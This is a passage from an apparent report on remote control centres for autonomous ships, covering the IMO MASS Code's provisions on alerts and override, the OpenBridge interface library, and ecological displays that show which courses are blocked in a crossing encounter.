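To settle the matter for a particular centre, the surveyor could have an operator work on one ship, raise an alarm on another, and measure how long the operator takes to describe the situation correctly and respond. IMO wants remote operators to take part in validating systems in realistic scenarios before certification, and the test would fit well there. Without an agreed time limit, though, two surveyors could reach different verdicts on the same trial.

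The provision on explainability is less useful to an operator than its title suggests. Most of it concerns whether "relevant personnel" understand the technology and how its makers developed it, and whether others can audit the methods, data and documents. A supplier could plausibly satisfy this with a manual and a training course, even if the screen gave no reason for a turn. The provision also covers "all decision-making processes", so a strict flag state could require the screen to show a reason, but it does not have to.

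Two other provisions concern the display more directly. Section 10.7, on controllability, calls for "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information" and for indicators of what the system is doing. Under section 16.4.2, the navigation system should make its information and "all analysis accessible as necessary", including its predictions. Together they could cover everything the operator in the crossing encounter needs to know, from what the ship has detected to why it will turn. But the code does not list what must be on the screen, so someone has to decide what is "sufficient" and "necessary".

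### Alerts, takeover and the planned turn

The chapter on alerts is more precise, partly because it builds on an existing IMO standard for bridge alerts. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert. The alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. The crew of *Viking Sky* apparently lacked such information when their low-oil alarms appeared. When an operator acknowledges an alert at one station, the other relevant stations should show this. Only the operator in charge of the task should be able to silence the alert. The master should receive alerts at all times.

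Under the provisions that deal directly with fleets, an operator should be able to hand over the alerts of selected ships to another station, and an abnormal condition that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. A surveyor could test these provisions in an afternoon. A good additional test, based on the mistake at Dover, would be to have a simulated ship approach a danger, silence the alarm with each available command, and check whether it sounds again as the ship gets closer.

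Override is also fairly easy to test. The operator should be able to take control "immediately" but should also have ample time to understand the situation first. These requirements are compatible if, as Porathe proposes, the automation continues its manoeuvre in the meantime. The means of override should also be independent of the system it controls. A button that depended on the navigation software would probably fail this requirement, because it could fail when the software did. A surveyor would have to check for this dependence in the system's documents or by making the software fail, since a working button looks the same either way.

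Under the chapter on remote operations, the operator should know the state of the connection, which systems can be controlled and from where. The operator should also know when the ship has left its "operational envelope", the conditions in which it can operate safely. A surveyor could quickly test whether the operator notices a lost connection by disconnecting the link. The same chapter calls for information "in a form that allows the remote operators" to understand it, which a surveyor could judge only by questioning operators.

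The largest gap is that the code does not require the ship's planned manoeuvre to be shown on a screen. Section 16.4.3, on avoiding collisions, covers whether the ship's action is timely, is based on an assessment of the risk and avoids creating another danger. The closest provision is section 16.4.4, under which the system should alert the master if circumstances require a deviation from the voyage plan.

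In the crossing encounter, own ship turns 40° to starboard and is closest to the other ship 16 minutes later. At 12 knots it would by then be about two miles off its planned track, so an alert seems to be due. However, the same section lets the ship deviate within predefined limits, and an owner who set wide limits could argue the turn fell within them. An alert that the ship must leave its route might also not show which way it will turn or when.

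Section 16.4.1 requires the master to approve any modification of the voyage plan. If an avoiding turn counted as a modification, the software would have to wait for approval before each one. IMO presumably did not intend this for a ship that avoids collisions autonomously, but the text does not clearly separate a temporary deviation from a change of plan. This matters for the display because an operator has to know whether a turn on the screen is waiting for approval or will happen without it.

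### What remains unstandardised ashore

None of the code's 24 chapters refers to the display performance standard, the 2019 guidelines or IEC 62288. The ship must meet the usual international requirements for navigation equipment, but the centre's designers can choose the desk layout, the form of the fleet overview and the colours that indicate a ship's condition. They can also choose how to show the system's confidence and the reason for a manoeuvre.

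The most serious omission is a common set of symbols for planned autonomous manoeuvres. One supplier might draw a dashed line for a turn that needs the operator's approval, while another draws the same line for a turn the ship will make by itself. An operator used to the second supplier's display could see the line on the first, assume the ship was about to turn, and move on to another ship without approving the turn. Good training would reduce this risk, but an operator handling several ships at once is likely to rely on habit.

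Certification could add to the differences. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that the flag states of a centre's ships are responsible for certifying it, so a centre with ships under three flags would need three certificates. One flag state might require a written reason beside each planned turn while another accepted a manual instead, and an operator could then have different displays for ships handled from the same desk.

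Classification societies such as DNV, which certify ships, could write more precise interface rules for remote centres, so that suppliers would know what to build and surveyors would know what to test. But each society's rules apply only to what it certifies, so the societies would have to coordinate their rules to produce common symbols. A shared design library such as OpenBridge, whose developers say it complies with the existing display rules, might spread common symbols sooner.

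IMO has planned a trial period, called the experience-building phase, before it makes the code mandatory. By early October 2026, the Maritime Safety Committee had not acted on it. According to IMO, the Committee is due to re-establish a working group at its December 2026 session to develop the phase's framework. DNV expects the phase to collect information on how autonomous ships are used, including operational data, its formats and who has access to it. This information would be of little use for assessing interfaces unless it also included what the operator could see at the time and how they responded.

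IMO plans to develop the mandatory code in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, so that it can enter into force on 1 January 2032. DNV calls this the earliest date and says the Committee may have to revisit it. IMO can also adopt the code before the experience-building phase is complete, so the general wording on transparency could become binding before anyone has agreed what an operator must be able to see.

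## OpenBridge: one design library for ship and shore

IMO's mandatory code will not take effect before 2032, but suppliers are already choosing symbols and layouts for control centres. OpenBridge offers them a free set in its design system, a shared library of interface components, rules and code that different suppliers can use to build screens that look and behave alike. The Ocean Industries Concept Lab, a research group at the Oslo School of Architecture and Design, leads its development with partners from industry, government and research. Kjetil Nordby, a professor of interaction design, founded OpenBridge and manages the lab.

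The project began with the ship's bridge. Mallam (2019), in slides introducing OpenBridge, cited a count of more than 30 equipment brands on a single bridge. Even if every maker designed a tidy product, the bridge as a whole would still be inconsistent. Nordby wrote that the industry knew the problem well, but that regulations and the usual way of developing maritime equipment made it difficult to solve.

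OpenBridge dates its first research project to 2017–2019, when a small consortium produced a trial version. The public release followed in March 2020. Version 3.0 added templates for ECDIS, radar and conning displays, according to The Maritime Executive's *OpenBridge 3.0 Launched* (2021). For several years, the library consisted mainly of drawings and written rules, and many suppliers separately programmed the same components.

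The project asked companies to share that cost by contributing between 20,000 and 250,000 Norwegian kroner (roughly €1,800 to €22,000) towards a common code library. Members could say which components they wanted first and had the new code to themselves for a year. The library launched publicly in April 2026 with 200 coded components, according to MarineLink's *OpenBridge Open-Source Code Library Designed to Boost Shipping Safety* (2026).

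### What the library contains

The OpenBridge code plan divides the system into an application framework, generic components and content modules. The application framework covers what nearly every program needs, such as moving between pages, showing alerts, dimming the screen and finding help. Generic components are ordinary parts like buttons and menus. Content modules hold more specialised material, including ship's instruments, map parts, graphs and over 1,500 icons. If two suppliers used the same buttons but only one adopted the application framework, an operator would recognise the buttons but might still have to hunt for the settings page.

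OpenBridge's four colour palettes are bright, day, dusk and night. A developer selects the palette for a whole page with one setting, as OpenBridge's installation guide shows. On a ship, a dark screen at night helps the navigator see out of the window. In a control centre, the palette should suit the light in the room. An operator working at noon may be supervising a ship sailing in darkness, so the screen needs another way to show that it is night at the ship.

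The alert components follow the international standard for bridge alert management. OpenBridge's *Alerts, BAM & CAM* also proposes a "central alert management" system for other applications, with a history of past alerts and functions for blocking or shelving an alert (setting it aside for a time). These functions could help an operator with several ships stop repeated nuisance alarms. They also create the same danger as at Dover, where an operator chose the wrong command and the alarm did not sound again. A centre that adopted them would have to keep blocked and shelved alerts visible, and sort them by ship in line with the MASS Code.

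OpenBridge hopes that companies which follow its guideline will automatically meet international rules. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* more cautiously tells developers to adapt each application to the regulations for its type and area of use. That caution seems right, because the project's list of the rules it considered includes IMO's 2019 guidelines but only the 2014 edition of IEC 62288. The 2021 edition incorporated the 2019 changes. The list may be out of date, but a supplier would still need to check the finished display against the current edition.

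### One indicator from drawing to screen

A rudder indicator is an example of how these parts fit together. It displays the rudder's actual angle and, if the supplier wants, the angle that a person or the automation has ordered.

A designer starts with the guideline's documentation on instruments, then opens the library in Figma, an online tool for drawing interfaces, and places an indicator in the drawing of a new screen. OpenBridge's *Design resources* recommends studying its example screens first to learn how layout and spacing work. If a component is missing, designers can draw their own and offer it to the project.

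The code library follows the Figma library, according to OpenBridge's *Developer resources*. An early code package on npm, a public store of program code, shows what a developer has to write. A single line puts the indicator on the screen with five settings:

- the actual rudder angle, which is 5 degrees in the example
- the ordered angle, or "set point", which is 3 degrees
- a "clip angle" of 60 degrees, which apparently limits the scale
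- a switch that shows or hides the ordered angle
- a switch that shows or hides the port and starboard markings

The supplier's software then has to keep both angles up to date with data from the ship. The indicator draws whatever values it receives, so if the connection froze, the operator would see a steady, normal-looking rudder unless the supplier had added a check for old data. This is a minor weakness on a bridge, where the officer can feel the ship turn, but ashore it could hide the loss of contact from the operator.

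Alphatron Marine, a supplier of bridge equipment, puts a rudder indicator on its conning display next to the heading, rate of turn and speed. Its engineers assemble the display from the company's own widget library, which follows the OpenBridge standard. *OpenBridge 5.0 integrated in AlphaMINDS* describes how the company adopted version 5.0. inSCADA, which makes software for monitoring industrial equipment, instead packs OpenBridge's official code, including the rudder indicator, into one file that its customers can load into a web page.

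Both suppliers therefore start from the same design, but perhaps from different versions. The official code implements version 6, and MarineLink's *OpenBridge 6.0 Design Framework Released* (2025) lists "reengineered" instruments among that version's changes. Unless Alphatron Marine has updated its widgets since, an operator who used both screens might see an older and a newer version of the same indicator. The palettes can also differ, since OpenBridge's guide describes four, while inSCADA's describes five, which developers select differently.

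Suppliers may also change the design deliberately. They can apply their own branding, decide where the indicator goes and what appears beside it, and switch off the ordered angle. OpenBridge makes it easier for suppliers to be consistent and "strongly" encourages them to keep the core visual style, but it has no approval process yet, so it cannot reject a screen that departs from that style. The project says it may introduce a voluntary scheme.

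Another limitation of the early rudder indicator for autonomous ships is that none of its five settings records who ordered the angle. On a ship with a helmsman, it is usually obvious who gave the order. An operator ashore who sees the rudder move to starboard needs to know whether the collision avoidance system or a colleague ordered the turn, or whether the rudder moved without an order. Suppliers could add labels beside the indicator, but their labels might differ.

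### From the bridge to the control centre

Work on shore interfaces began before the code library existed. Fugro, which surveys the seabed and operates uncrewed vessels, explored with the lab how OpenBridge could bring together control systems from different suppliers at sea and on land. In a press release carried by The Maritime Executive, *Fugro & Ocean Industries Concept Lab Unify Offshore Control Systems* (2022), Fugro's director of innovation said the work had "improved business efficiencies", but the release includes no figures. The release is better evidence of why a survey company wants a common interface, since Fugro was adding more and more vessels and equipment to its centres.

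OpenRemote, a research project running from 2023 to 2027, addresses the same problem on a larger scale. In *Embracing open innovation in ROC workplace design*, Nordby (2024) reported that the project had 22 partners and aimed to produce a free guideline for centres that combine equipment from several suppliers. An operator should then be able to move between centres, between ships in the same centre, or from a ship to the shore without learning a new interface each time. A presentation published by SINTEF lists Kongsberg Maritime, Massterly, Fugro, DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority among the participants, so the project includes companies that build and run centres as well as bodies that would have to approve them.

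OpenRemote is meant to add support for distributed situation awareness and human-automation interaction to OpenBridge, which making a rudder indicator look the same everywhere does not provide. Situation awareness is distributed when people in different places each know part of the situation. For example, a ship's crew might know that a pump is leaking, while the operator ashore knows that the ship is about to need full power. Human-automation interaction includes how the operator follows the automation's work and takes over from it.

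In early 2024, Nordby still described support for human-automation interaction as future work, along with communication systems and adapting the library to desks ashore. The 2026 code launch made the existing components easier to use but did not by itself complete this research.

### What the library can show of an autonomous ship

OpenBridge covers the ship's present state much better than the ship's planned actions. Its "automation" heading can be misleading, because most of the components under it represent pumps, valves, tanks and electrical circuits. An engineer supervising machinery from ashore could use these components immediately.

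| What the operator needs to see | State of the library |
|---|---|
| Heading, speed, rudder and thrusters | Coded components |
| Alerts | Coded components, plus a design proposal for managing them centrally |
| Limits and advice shown inside an instrument | Part of the design guideline since version 6.0 |
| Several autonomous ships at once | Concepts and prototypes |
| Who knows what, on board and ashore | A research aim of OpenRemote |
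| A planned avoiding manoeuvre, its reason and the system's confidence | No dedicated component among those that inSCADA and OpenBridge's overview of design cases name |

The last row needs some caution because inSCADA names only some of the 186 components it counts, and version 6.0 introduced a section on manoeuvres that might help with drawing a planned turn. OpenBridge also says it has examples for remote operations, but none of the six design cases in its overview is specifically about supervising an autonomous ship. They cover instruments, automation, augmented reality, small screens, alerts and application patterns.

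Designers have used the library to explore that task. *OpenRemote Beta*, a design project in the Oslo school's archive, builds on OpenBridge and proposes a way for one operator to monitor several autonomous ships. It addresses the risk that the operator gets lost in the system's complexity and misses an unexpected event. Yang's ferry interface is another example. These projects show that designers can build such screens with OpenBridge, but the screens in student prototypes are not yet components that other suppliers can download.

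OpenBridge has much of what a developer would need to build Porathe's alarm display, which appears automatically and counts down to the ship's manoeuvre. The coded library has pie charts, circular progress indicators, icons, buttons and a frame for alerts, and the design guideline includes map components for the chart. The developer would still have to invent a way to draw the planned route and, most importantly, a symbol for a turn that needs the operator's approval.

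Funding may partly determine whether OpenBridge fills this gap. Contributing companies had a say in which components the programmers built first, and a company that sells bridge displays today has more use for a thruster indicator than for a symbol showing an autonomous ship's intentions. OpenRemote's public funding helps by letting researchers work on a display before many suppliers want to buy it.

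### Who uses it and what they have tested

Nearly all the adoption figures come from the project, and they count different things. Marine-Pilots.com's *Ocean Industries Concept Lab* links to an October 2020 report that over 300 companies had registered within six months of the release. *Developing User Interface Standards for Energy-Conscious and Safe Maritime Operations* (Nordby, Gernez and Mallam, 2023) puts the number at over 1,000 by 2023. Before the code launch, people had downloaded the design files more than 7,000 times. These figures may overstate adoption, since registering and downloading are free and one designer might download several versions.

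Nordby, Gernez and Mallam also write that the partners in OpenZero, a related project on energy use, have delivered systems to over 50,000 ships, about half the world's fleet. This figure counts ships with any of the partners' systems, not just those with OpenBridge displays, and companies such as Kongsberg Maritime were supplying ships long before OpenBridge existed. It does suggest how far the design could spread if those companies used it in all their new products.

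Named products are firmer evidence. Besides Alphatron Marine's conning display, Beijer Electronics' *OpenBridge Design System* offers a template with buttons, icons and menus ready for use in the company's own design software. According to MarineLink, Kongsberg, Maritime Robotics, Norwegian Electric System and SEAM have shown how they use OpenBridge in products that include controls for uncrewed vessels and a remote operation centre for large ships. Suppliers clearly find OpenBridge worth using, but this does not show whether operators make fewer mistakes with it.

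Published accounts give little evidence on that question. The user-testing framework released with version 6.0 is a set of methods and does not itself show results. Nordby reported "promising results" from applying OpenBridge to underwater and surface vehicles, and Fugro reported a "positive impact", but neither account gives the number of participants, their tasks or the measure of success. The two reviewers of Yang's prototype judged one ferry interface and did not compare it with one built from other components.

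A useful experiment would measure how well operators switch between ships. One group could supervise two ships whose displays both used OpenBridge, while another supervised the same ships with each supplier's own design. To assess safety, the researchers would raise an alarm on one ship while the operator was busy with the other, then record how long the operator took to find the planned turn and whether they sent any command to the wrong ship.

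### Doubts about a shared library

Good components do not guarantee a good control centre, because an operator can have well-drawn instruments and still not know which ship to look at first. OpenBridge's application framework goes beyond single components, but it mostly arranges one application at a time. Designers have to study the work to decide what an operator should see about a fleet, and a component library cannot replace that study. OpenRemote is studying the whole workplace.

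Consistency also has a drawback peculiar to control centres. When two ships have different displays, the operator can more easily tell which ship is on the screen. A common design removes that cue, and an operator in a hurry could slow down the wrong ship. Consistent displays are still better, because operators would otherwise have to adjust to a different layout each time they switched ships. To replace the lost cue, any screen that accepts commands should show the ship's name, and perhaps a picture or outline of its hull, in a prominent, fixed place. There was little need for this on a ship's bridge, which controls only one ship.

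A shared library could also spread a design flaw, such as the menu option that apparently disabled an alarm on *Ovit*. If the standard alert button were easy to misread, operators in many centres might misread it in the same way, and experience with one supplier's equipment would no longer help them notice the problem in another's.

Against this, many more people examine an open library, and one correction can help every supplier. The plan for the code library makes Nordby responsible for setting up a feedback loop for weaknesses that developers discover. This is better than 30 makers each having to find the same fault alone. But a correction reaches a control centre only after OpenBridge updates its stable code, which it does about once a quarter, and the supplier installs the new version, tests the product and delivers it. Alphatron Marine has its own widgets, which its engineers would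 have to correct separately. Several projects still use version 5.0 of the design, and OpenBridge no longer maintains 4.0. The library would be safer if suppliers published which version each product uses, because a centre could then quickly find out whether a known fault affected its screens.

Some suppliers may not want to look like their competitors, because a distinctive interface helps to sell equipment and gives customers whose crews have learned it a reason to buy from the same maker again. OpenBridge answers that companies have been paying to develop practically identical buttons and instruments, and that sharing these frees their designers to work on more advanced features. An article in HANSA, a German shipping magazine, reported that the library had 760 components and similarly argued that many companies would find it very costly to develop and maintain such a system in-house.

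This answer is convincing for a rudder indicator, because few buyers choose a ship's equipment by how its rudder indicator looks, but it is less convincing for displays of what an autonomous ship intends to do. Suppliers of collision avoidance systems are likely to compete on these displays as an advanced feature, so they have the least reason to share the symbols that an operator with ships from several suppliers most needs to be the same. A buyer such as Massterly or Fugro, both already partners in OpenRemote, could change this by asking for common symbols in its contracts.

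## Work domain analysis and ecological interfaces for navigation

Before choosing components from a library such as OpenBridge, designers can do a task analysis, listing the steps of the operator's work and providing the information needed for each. In a crossing encounter, the steps might be to check the CPA, work out which ship gives way, choose a turn, and watch the other ship until clear. A screen built from this list suits an encounter that develops as the designers expected. If the other ship turns without warning, or the usual turn would lead over a sandbank, the operator may need information that the designers did not include for any step.

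Work domain analysis describes what a ship is for and what limits its movement, such as other vessels, shallow water, the COLREGs and how tightly the hull can turn. It does not prescribe the order of the operator's steps. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised its main tool, the abstraction hierarchy, in the 1980s. Kim Vicente later made work domain analysis the first of five stages in a larger method, cognitive work analysis, whose other stages cover decisions, strategies, the division of work and the skills people need. Vicente argued that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen in an "open" system, so its operators cannot rely on prepared procedures alone. Procee, Borst and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Functional Augmented Reality in Marine Navigation*, apply this argument to ships, which sail among other vessels that mostly choose their own routes.

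An ecological interface displays these limits so that the operator can see which actions are still possible. "Ecological" here refers to the relation between people and their working environment.

### Five levels, from purpose to equipment

The abstraction hierarchy describes the same ship at five levels, each of which is the means to the level above and the reason for the level below. In Procee and colleagues' hierarchy for avoiding collisions, the rudder produces the sideways force that turns the ship, the turn changes its direction, and the new direction serves both progress along the route and separation from traffic. They left grounding for later papers. The table extends their hierarchy to shoals and adds what a display would need at each level.

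| Level | Question | Keeping clear of traffic and shoals | Display element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What is the ship for? | Reaching port on time without a collision or grounding | The route and arrival time, updated for any detour |
| Abstract function | What has to stay true? | A minimum distance from other ships and enough water under the keel | Courses and areas that would break either limit |
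| Generalised function | Which activities keep it true? | Tracking traffic, applying the COLREGs, changing course or speed | Each ship's CPA, which ship gives way, and courses the rules exclude |
| Physical function | What can the equipment do? | Turn, stop and detect objects | Turning circle, stopping distance, radar coverage and faults |
| Physical form | What is where, and in what state? | Own ship's position and draught, other ships, depths, rudder angle | Chart symbols, depths and instruments such as the rudder indicator |

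Conventional displays are best at showing the information at the bottom of the table. Rasmussen criticised designs that gave each sensor its own indicator and expected operators to work out the state of the system, and Procee and colleagues consider this typical of a modern bridge. On *Ovit*, for example, the officers had the draught and the charted depths from the lowest level, but the default safety contour gave them no valid limit at the second level.

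Designers can check a hierarchy before they draw the interface. Park and Myung (2012), in *A Study on Ecological Interface Design for Navy Ship's Radar Display*, gave theirs to four experienced radar operators along with five scenarios, including a rudder failure that let the ship drift towards shallow water and a sudden fuel leak in a narrow channel. They traced each decision through the levels to see whether the hierarchy contained the information that decision required. Designers who find an omission at this stage can correct it in the diagram, rather than having to rewrite and retest the software of a finished control centre.

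### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen also distinguished three ways trained people act. Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost automatic, such as holding a steady course. Rule-based behaviour means recognising a situation and applying a known response, as when an officer sees a ship crossing from starboard and gives way. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of how things work, which people need to do when no familiar rule fits.

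Procee and colleagues give the example of a buoy that is not on the chart. It may be a wave-measuring buoy well off to one side that someone forgot to chart, or it may mark a new wreck straight ahead, announced in a warning that the officer has not yet plotted. The officer has to decide which it is in the time available.

People take shortcuts where they can to avoid effort, and Procee and colleagues trace these on a "decision ladder". The ladder climbs from detecting an object to understanding the situation, then descends through choosing a goal to carrying out a procedure. An experienced officer often skips straight from observation to procedure. This is efficient and usually correct, but the officer has to be able to notice when a shortcut was wrong.

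An ecological interface should therefore let the operator work at the easiest level the situation allows, while keeping the information for harder reasoning in view. In the crossing encounter, moving a course pointer out of a coloured sector relies mostly on skill. A label identifying own ship as the give-way vessel helps the operator apply the rule. If the other ship then turns unexpectedly, the operator can reason from the courses still open.

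In the simulated encounters of *Cognitive Demands of Collision Avoidance in Simulated Ship Control*, mental demand rose markedly when the danger came from other ships breaking the rules. People had to watch those ships more closely and delay their own corrective action because they could not tell what the ships would do. A display designed only around the COLREGs would help least in these encounters.

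### Drawing the blocked courses

A simple ecological display for the crossing encounter is a ring of courses around own ship that marks every course with a CPA below a chosen limit, here 1 mile. Substituting the TCPA into the CPA formula gives

$$\mathrm{CPA} = \frac{|r_x v_y - r_y v_x|}{|\mathbf{v}|} = d\,|\sin\beta|$$

where *d* is the present distance between the ships and *β* is the angle between the other ship's relative motion and the straight line from it to own ship. If *β* is zero, the ships collide. While they are approaching, the CPA is below 1 mile whenever *β* is smaller than arcsin(1/*d*). The ships are 6.02 miles apart, so this angle is 9.56°.

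The remaining step is to find how own ship's course changes *β*. If own ship steers *θ* degrees to starboard of north at 12 knots, the relative velocity is **v** = −12(1 + sin *θ*, cos *θ*). Since both ships make 12 knots, a turn of *θ* rotates this vector by only half as much. On the present course, the relative motion misses own ship by 3.37°, so

$$\mathrm{CPA}(\theta) = 6.02\,\left|\sin\left(\frac{\theta}{2} - 3.37^\circ\right)\right|$$

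The CPA is below 1 mile when *θ*/2 is within 9.56° of 3.37°, that is, on any course from about 12° to port to about 26° to starboard. The formula reproduces the CPAs given earlier for the three courses.

A conventional table of nearby ships would list this one with a CPA of 0.35 miles in 21 minutes. That shows that own ship should act, but not that a small turn to starboard would make matters worse. At 7° to starboard, the CPA is practically zero, so an operator who cautiously turned 5° in the direction the rules favour would be almost on a collision course. The ring shows that this new course is still well inside the blocked sector and that a turn to starboard has to exceed 26°. It also shows that a smaller turn to port would clear the sector, so the display must mark Rule 15 as well as distance.

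The sector widens as the ships approach each other:

| Time of own ship's turn | Distance between ships (nautical miles) | Blocked courses |
|---|---|---|
| 21 minutes earlier | 12.0 | 6° to port to 13° to starboard |
| Now | 6.0 | 12° to port to 26° to starboard |
| 6 minutes later | 4.3 | 17° to port to 36° to starboard |
| 10 minutes later | 3.2 | 24° to port to 49° to starboard |

The planned turn of 40° enters the blocked sector after about seven and a half minutes. A remote operator returning from another ship could see the gap closing without calculation. Procee and colleagues say Dutch schools now teach a strategy of altering course slightly and early so that no risk of collision arises, and the first row shows why. The ring supports this strategy and a later, larger turn equally well, because it shows the available courses without prescribing one.

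### Adding rules, depth and speed

The ring so far is based only on distance. Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska (2015) designed a display that superimposes the combinations of course and speed that lead to a collision and those that break the COLREGs. In the crossing encounter, it should show the planned turn to starboard as allowed and the turn to port as excluded. *Heuristic Method of Safe Manoeuvre Selection Based on Collision Threat Parameters Areas* extends this kind of display to the risk of grounding and adds a recommended manoeuvre.

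Water depth can change which courses are safe. If shoals blocked the courses from 35° to 70° to starboard, the planned turn would run the ship aground, and only a nine-degree range of safe courses would remain between the traffic and the shoals. An operator with traffic on the radar and depths on the chart could find that gap, but would have to combine the two screens mentally.

If own ship holds its course and changes only its speed, any speed between about 7.5 and 14.9 knots brings the CPA below 1 mile. Slowing from 12 to 10.7 knots, which might seem prudent, leads to a collision, while slowing to 6 knots gives a CPA of about 1.6 miles. In *Using Augmented Reality to Improve Collision Avoidance and Resolution*, Procee, Borst and colleagues (2018) turned their analysis into a prototype that includes a diagram of possible headings and speeds. The horizontal axis shows heading, and the vertical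 axis shows speed from zero to the example ship's maximum of 16 knots. Shaded areas, called velocity obstacles, mark the combinations that would take own ship into another vessel's protected zone.

Blocked areas were used in navigation displays before ecological design. Fleischer, Lipsky and Tiblin (1973) patented a display for Sperry Rand, *Collision Avoidance Display Apparatus For Maneuverable Craft*, in which each ship's predicted track ended in an area to avoid. Thomas Degré and Xavier Lefèvre proposed a diagram of critical courses and speeds in 1981. Work domain analysis adds a way to find limits that a purely geometrical display leaves out, such as depth and the COLREGs.

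### How wide the blocked sector should be

The ring depends heavily on the chosen limit of 1 mile. To find a realistic figure, the 2018 paper analysed a week of AIS data from the Vlieland Junction, a busy crossing of shipping routes off the Dutch coast. The 805 ships that passed appeared to keep clear an ellipse extending about 500 metres to either side and 1,000 metres ahead and astern. About 30 captains and officers interviewed by cadets wanted more space, with no traffic within 1.25 miles of the bow or half a mile of the stern.

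If the ring used a limit of 500 metres in every direction, the blocked sector in the crossing encounter would shrink to courses between 2° and 12° to starboard. The present course would look open, although it passes only 650 metres ahead of a ship that own ship should avoid. With a limit of 1.25 miles, the sector would run from about 17° to port to 31° to starboard.

The AIS figures are a poor basis for a safety limit on the open sea. They come from crowded lanes, where ships often overtake at close range, and a distance that ships often keep is not necessarily safe. The display should show the limit in use beside the ring and let the operator change it to suit the waters.

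### Underwater vehicles

Fay, Roberts and Stanton, in *Exploring Ecological Interface Design for Future ROV Capabilities*, propose the same approach for remotely operated underwater vehicles, which a person on a ship steers through a cable. They distinguish physical information, such as how much fuel is left, from functional information, such as how far the vehicle can travel on that fuel. Their map shows the vehicle's range as a circle, so the operator can see whether the vehicle can reach the area of interest.

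Most traffic displays provide physical information. For example, *Maritime Head-up Display (mHUD)*, by Petermann, Alsos and colleagues, describes a prototype two-metre ring of lights that shows the bearings of ships, buoys and lighthouses around the operator. The ring helps the operator find an object but does not show its distance or which courses it blocks.

The range circle on the underwater map is easier to use than a fuel reading, but it may be too simple. A vehicle can go further with a current than against it, and if it has to return, it can use only about half its range on the way out. A functional display can be more misleading than a plain instrument when its model is wrong, because the operator no longer does the calculation that might reveal the mistake.

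Fay and colleagues also suggest showing why the system chose a route, for instance by highlighting the weak currents that make it economical. They argue that the operator would then not have to work out the reason from other parts of the screen. The paper is a proposal and includes no test with operators.

### What the experiments found

Park and Myung compared an ecological radar display with a conventional one in a simple simulation. Ten serving South Korean petty officers, who averaged almost seven years' experience with ship's radar, used both displays with three and with eight tracked ships. The simulation paused at intervals for the officers to answer a multiple-choice question. With the ecological display, they took less than half as long to answer routine questions and under a third as long to answer questions about unexpected events. Their average score on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire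 that rates workload on six scales, was 20.9 with the ecological display and 38.7 with the conventional one. The proportion of correct answers did not differ significantly.

These differences are large for such a small group, but they cannot be attributed to ecological design alone. The new display added a chart, a ranking of the three most threatening ships, and the range and best speed for the remaining fuel. Some of the questions were about this added information, such as the depth of the water or the recommended speed after a fuel leak. Park and Myung deliberately added the information without redesigning the graphics, so their experiment mainly shows that people find an answer faster when it is on the screen. Accuracy did not improve, which they attribute to the lack of a time limit. This explanation is plausible but untested.

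Danger areas trialled on the radar picture are more similar to the blocked-course ring. Pedersen, Inoue and Tsugane (2002) describe a technique that draws a cone-shaped danger region for each tracked ship. The navigator checks whether the tip of own ship's velocity arrow lies inside one of these regions and, if it does, can look for a manoeuvre that would move it out.

Grepne-Takle (2011) tested this display and a similar one against a standard automatic radar plotting aid, which calculates each tracked ship's course, speed and CPA. Experienced navigators from the Norwegian navy and final-year naval cadets sailed three increasingly difficult scenarios in a full-size bridge simulator. The main benefit of both new displays was a shorter reaction time. The cadets benefited in both simple and congested traffic, while the experienced navigators benefited mainly in congested traffic. This pattern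 makes sense if the displays replace a calculation that experts do easily until there are too many ships. However, the preferred display did not account for the COLREGs, so a navigator could still have reacted quickly by turning in the wrong direction.

*Effects of a New Navigation Support Display on Human Performance* found signs of better collision avoidance, better situation awareness and lower workload with a later version of the danger regions, but concluded that many more participants were needed to prove these effects. Together, these trials give reasonable support for the claim that showing blocked areas helps navigators react sooner, but much less support for the claim that ecological displays help most in unforeseen situations. Park and Myung mention an experiment in a simulated nuclear plant in which the conventional display did better in such situations, and suspect that the operators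 had not had enough practice with the new one.

### Including the collision avoidance system

In the analysis by Procee and colleagues, the officer on watch acts on the ship and its surroundings. On an autonomous ship, the collision avoidance system does much of this work, so the abstraction hierarchy should also include the system's safety margins, abilities and equipment.

The software's safety margins may differ from the operator's. Suppose the software accepts a CPA of half a mile in the crossing encounter, while the operator's company wants a full mile. The software's blocked sector would extend only from about 3° to port to about 16° to starboard, so it might turn 20° to starboard and pass at 0.7 miles. The turn would look like a malfunction on a ring that showed only the company's limit. If the ring showed both limits, the operator could see that the software was working as designed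 and decide whether 0.7 miles was enough in those waters.

The software may also reject courses that are physically safe, perhaps because the owner has limited how far the ship can leave its planned track. The display should mark these courses differently from those blocked by traffic, because a person taking control could still use them. A course may also look open because the sensors have missed a small fishing boat. If poor visibility or heavy seas take the ship outside its operational envelope, the display should show that the software's assessment of every course is doubtful.

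Some researchers have begun to display such limits. Zhang and colleagues describe a design that shows how robustly a ship can follow its path and avoid collisions, either as live progress bars or as coloured areas on the chart. The operator can see the safety margin shrink as disturbances increase, and prepare to take over before the software reaches its limit.

The display also has to show who is in control, because the same open course may be available to the operator or only to the software. In sea and interface tests, *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) found that the display had to show this explicitly and constantly when operators were under time pressure. The paper treats its findings as preliminary because each test used a single scenario and few people.

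A wider analysis would include the control centre. Man (2019) argues in *Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology* that designers of complex systems miss important problems if they study only a user and a screen. For a remote operator, the limits include whether a colleague is free to take over another ship and the delay in the connection, since an order may arrive too late for the ship to take a course that was open.

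### Cost, clutter and sensor data

Work domain analysis takes time, and engineers designed useful danger displays without it. The effort is easiest to justify if suppliers share the result. Most of the hierarchy for avoiding traffic applies to any ship, and a project such as OpenBridge could publish it with its components. The software's limits would need a separate analysis for each system and another check after major updates. But that analysis is probably the most valuable part, because nobody can derive those limits from the ships' positions.

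Dependence on good sensor data is a more serious problem. Procee and colleagues note that radar tracking needs about three minutes to become reliable again after either ship changes course or speed. AIS data arrive faster, but the other ship supplies them and AIS has no built-in check of their accuracy. Errors in either source also affect a CPA in a table, but on a ring they can make a whole range of courses look safe. The edges of that range should therefore show how uncertain the data are.

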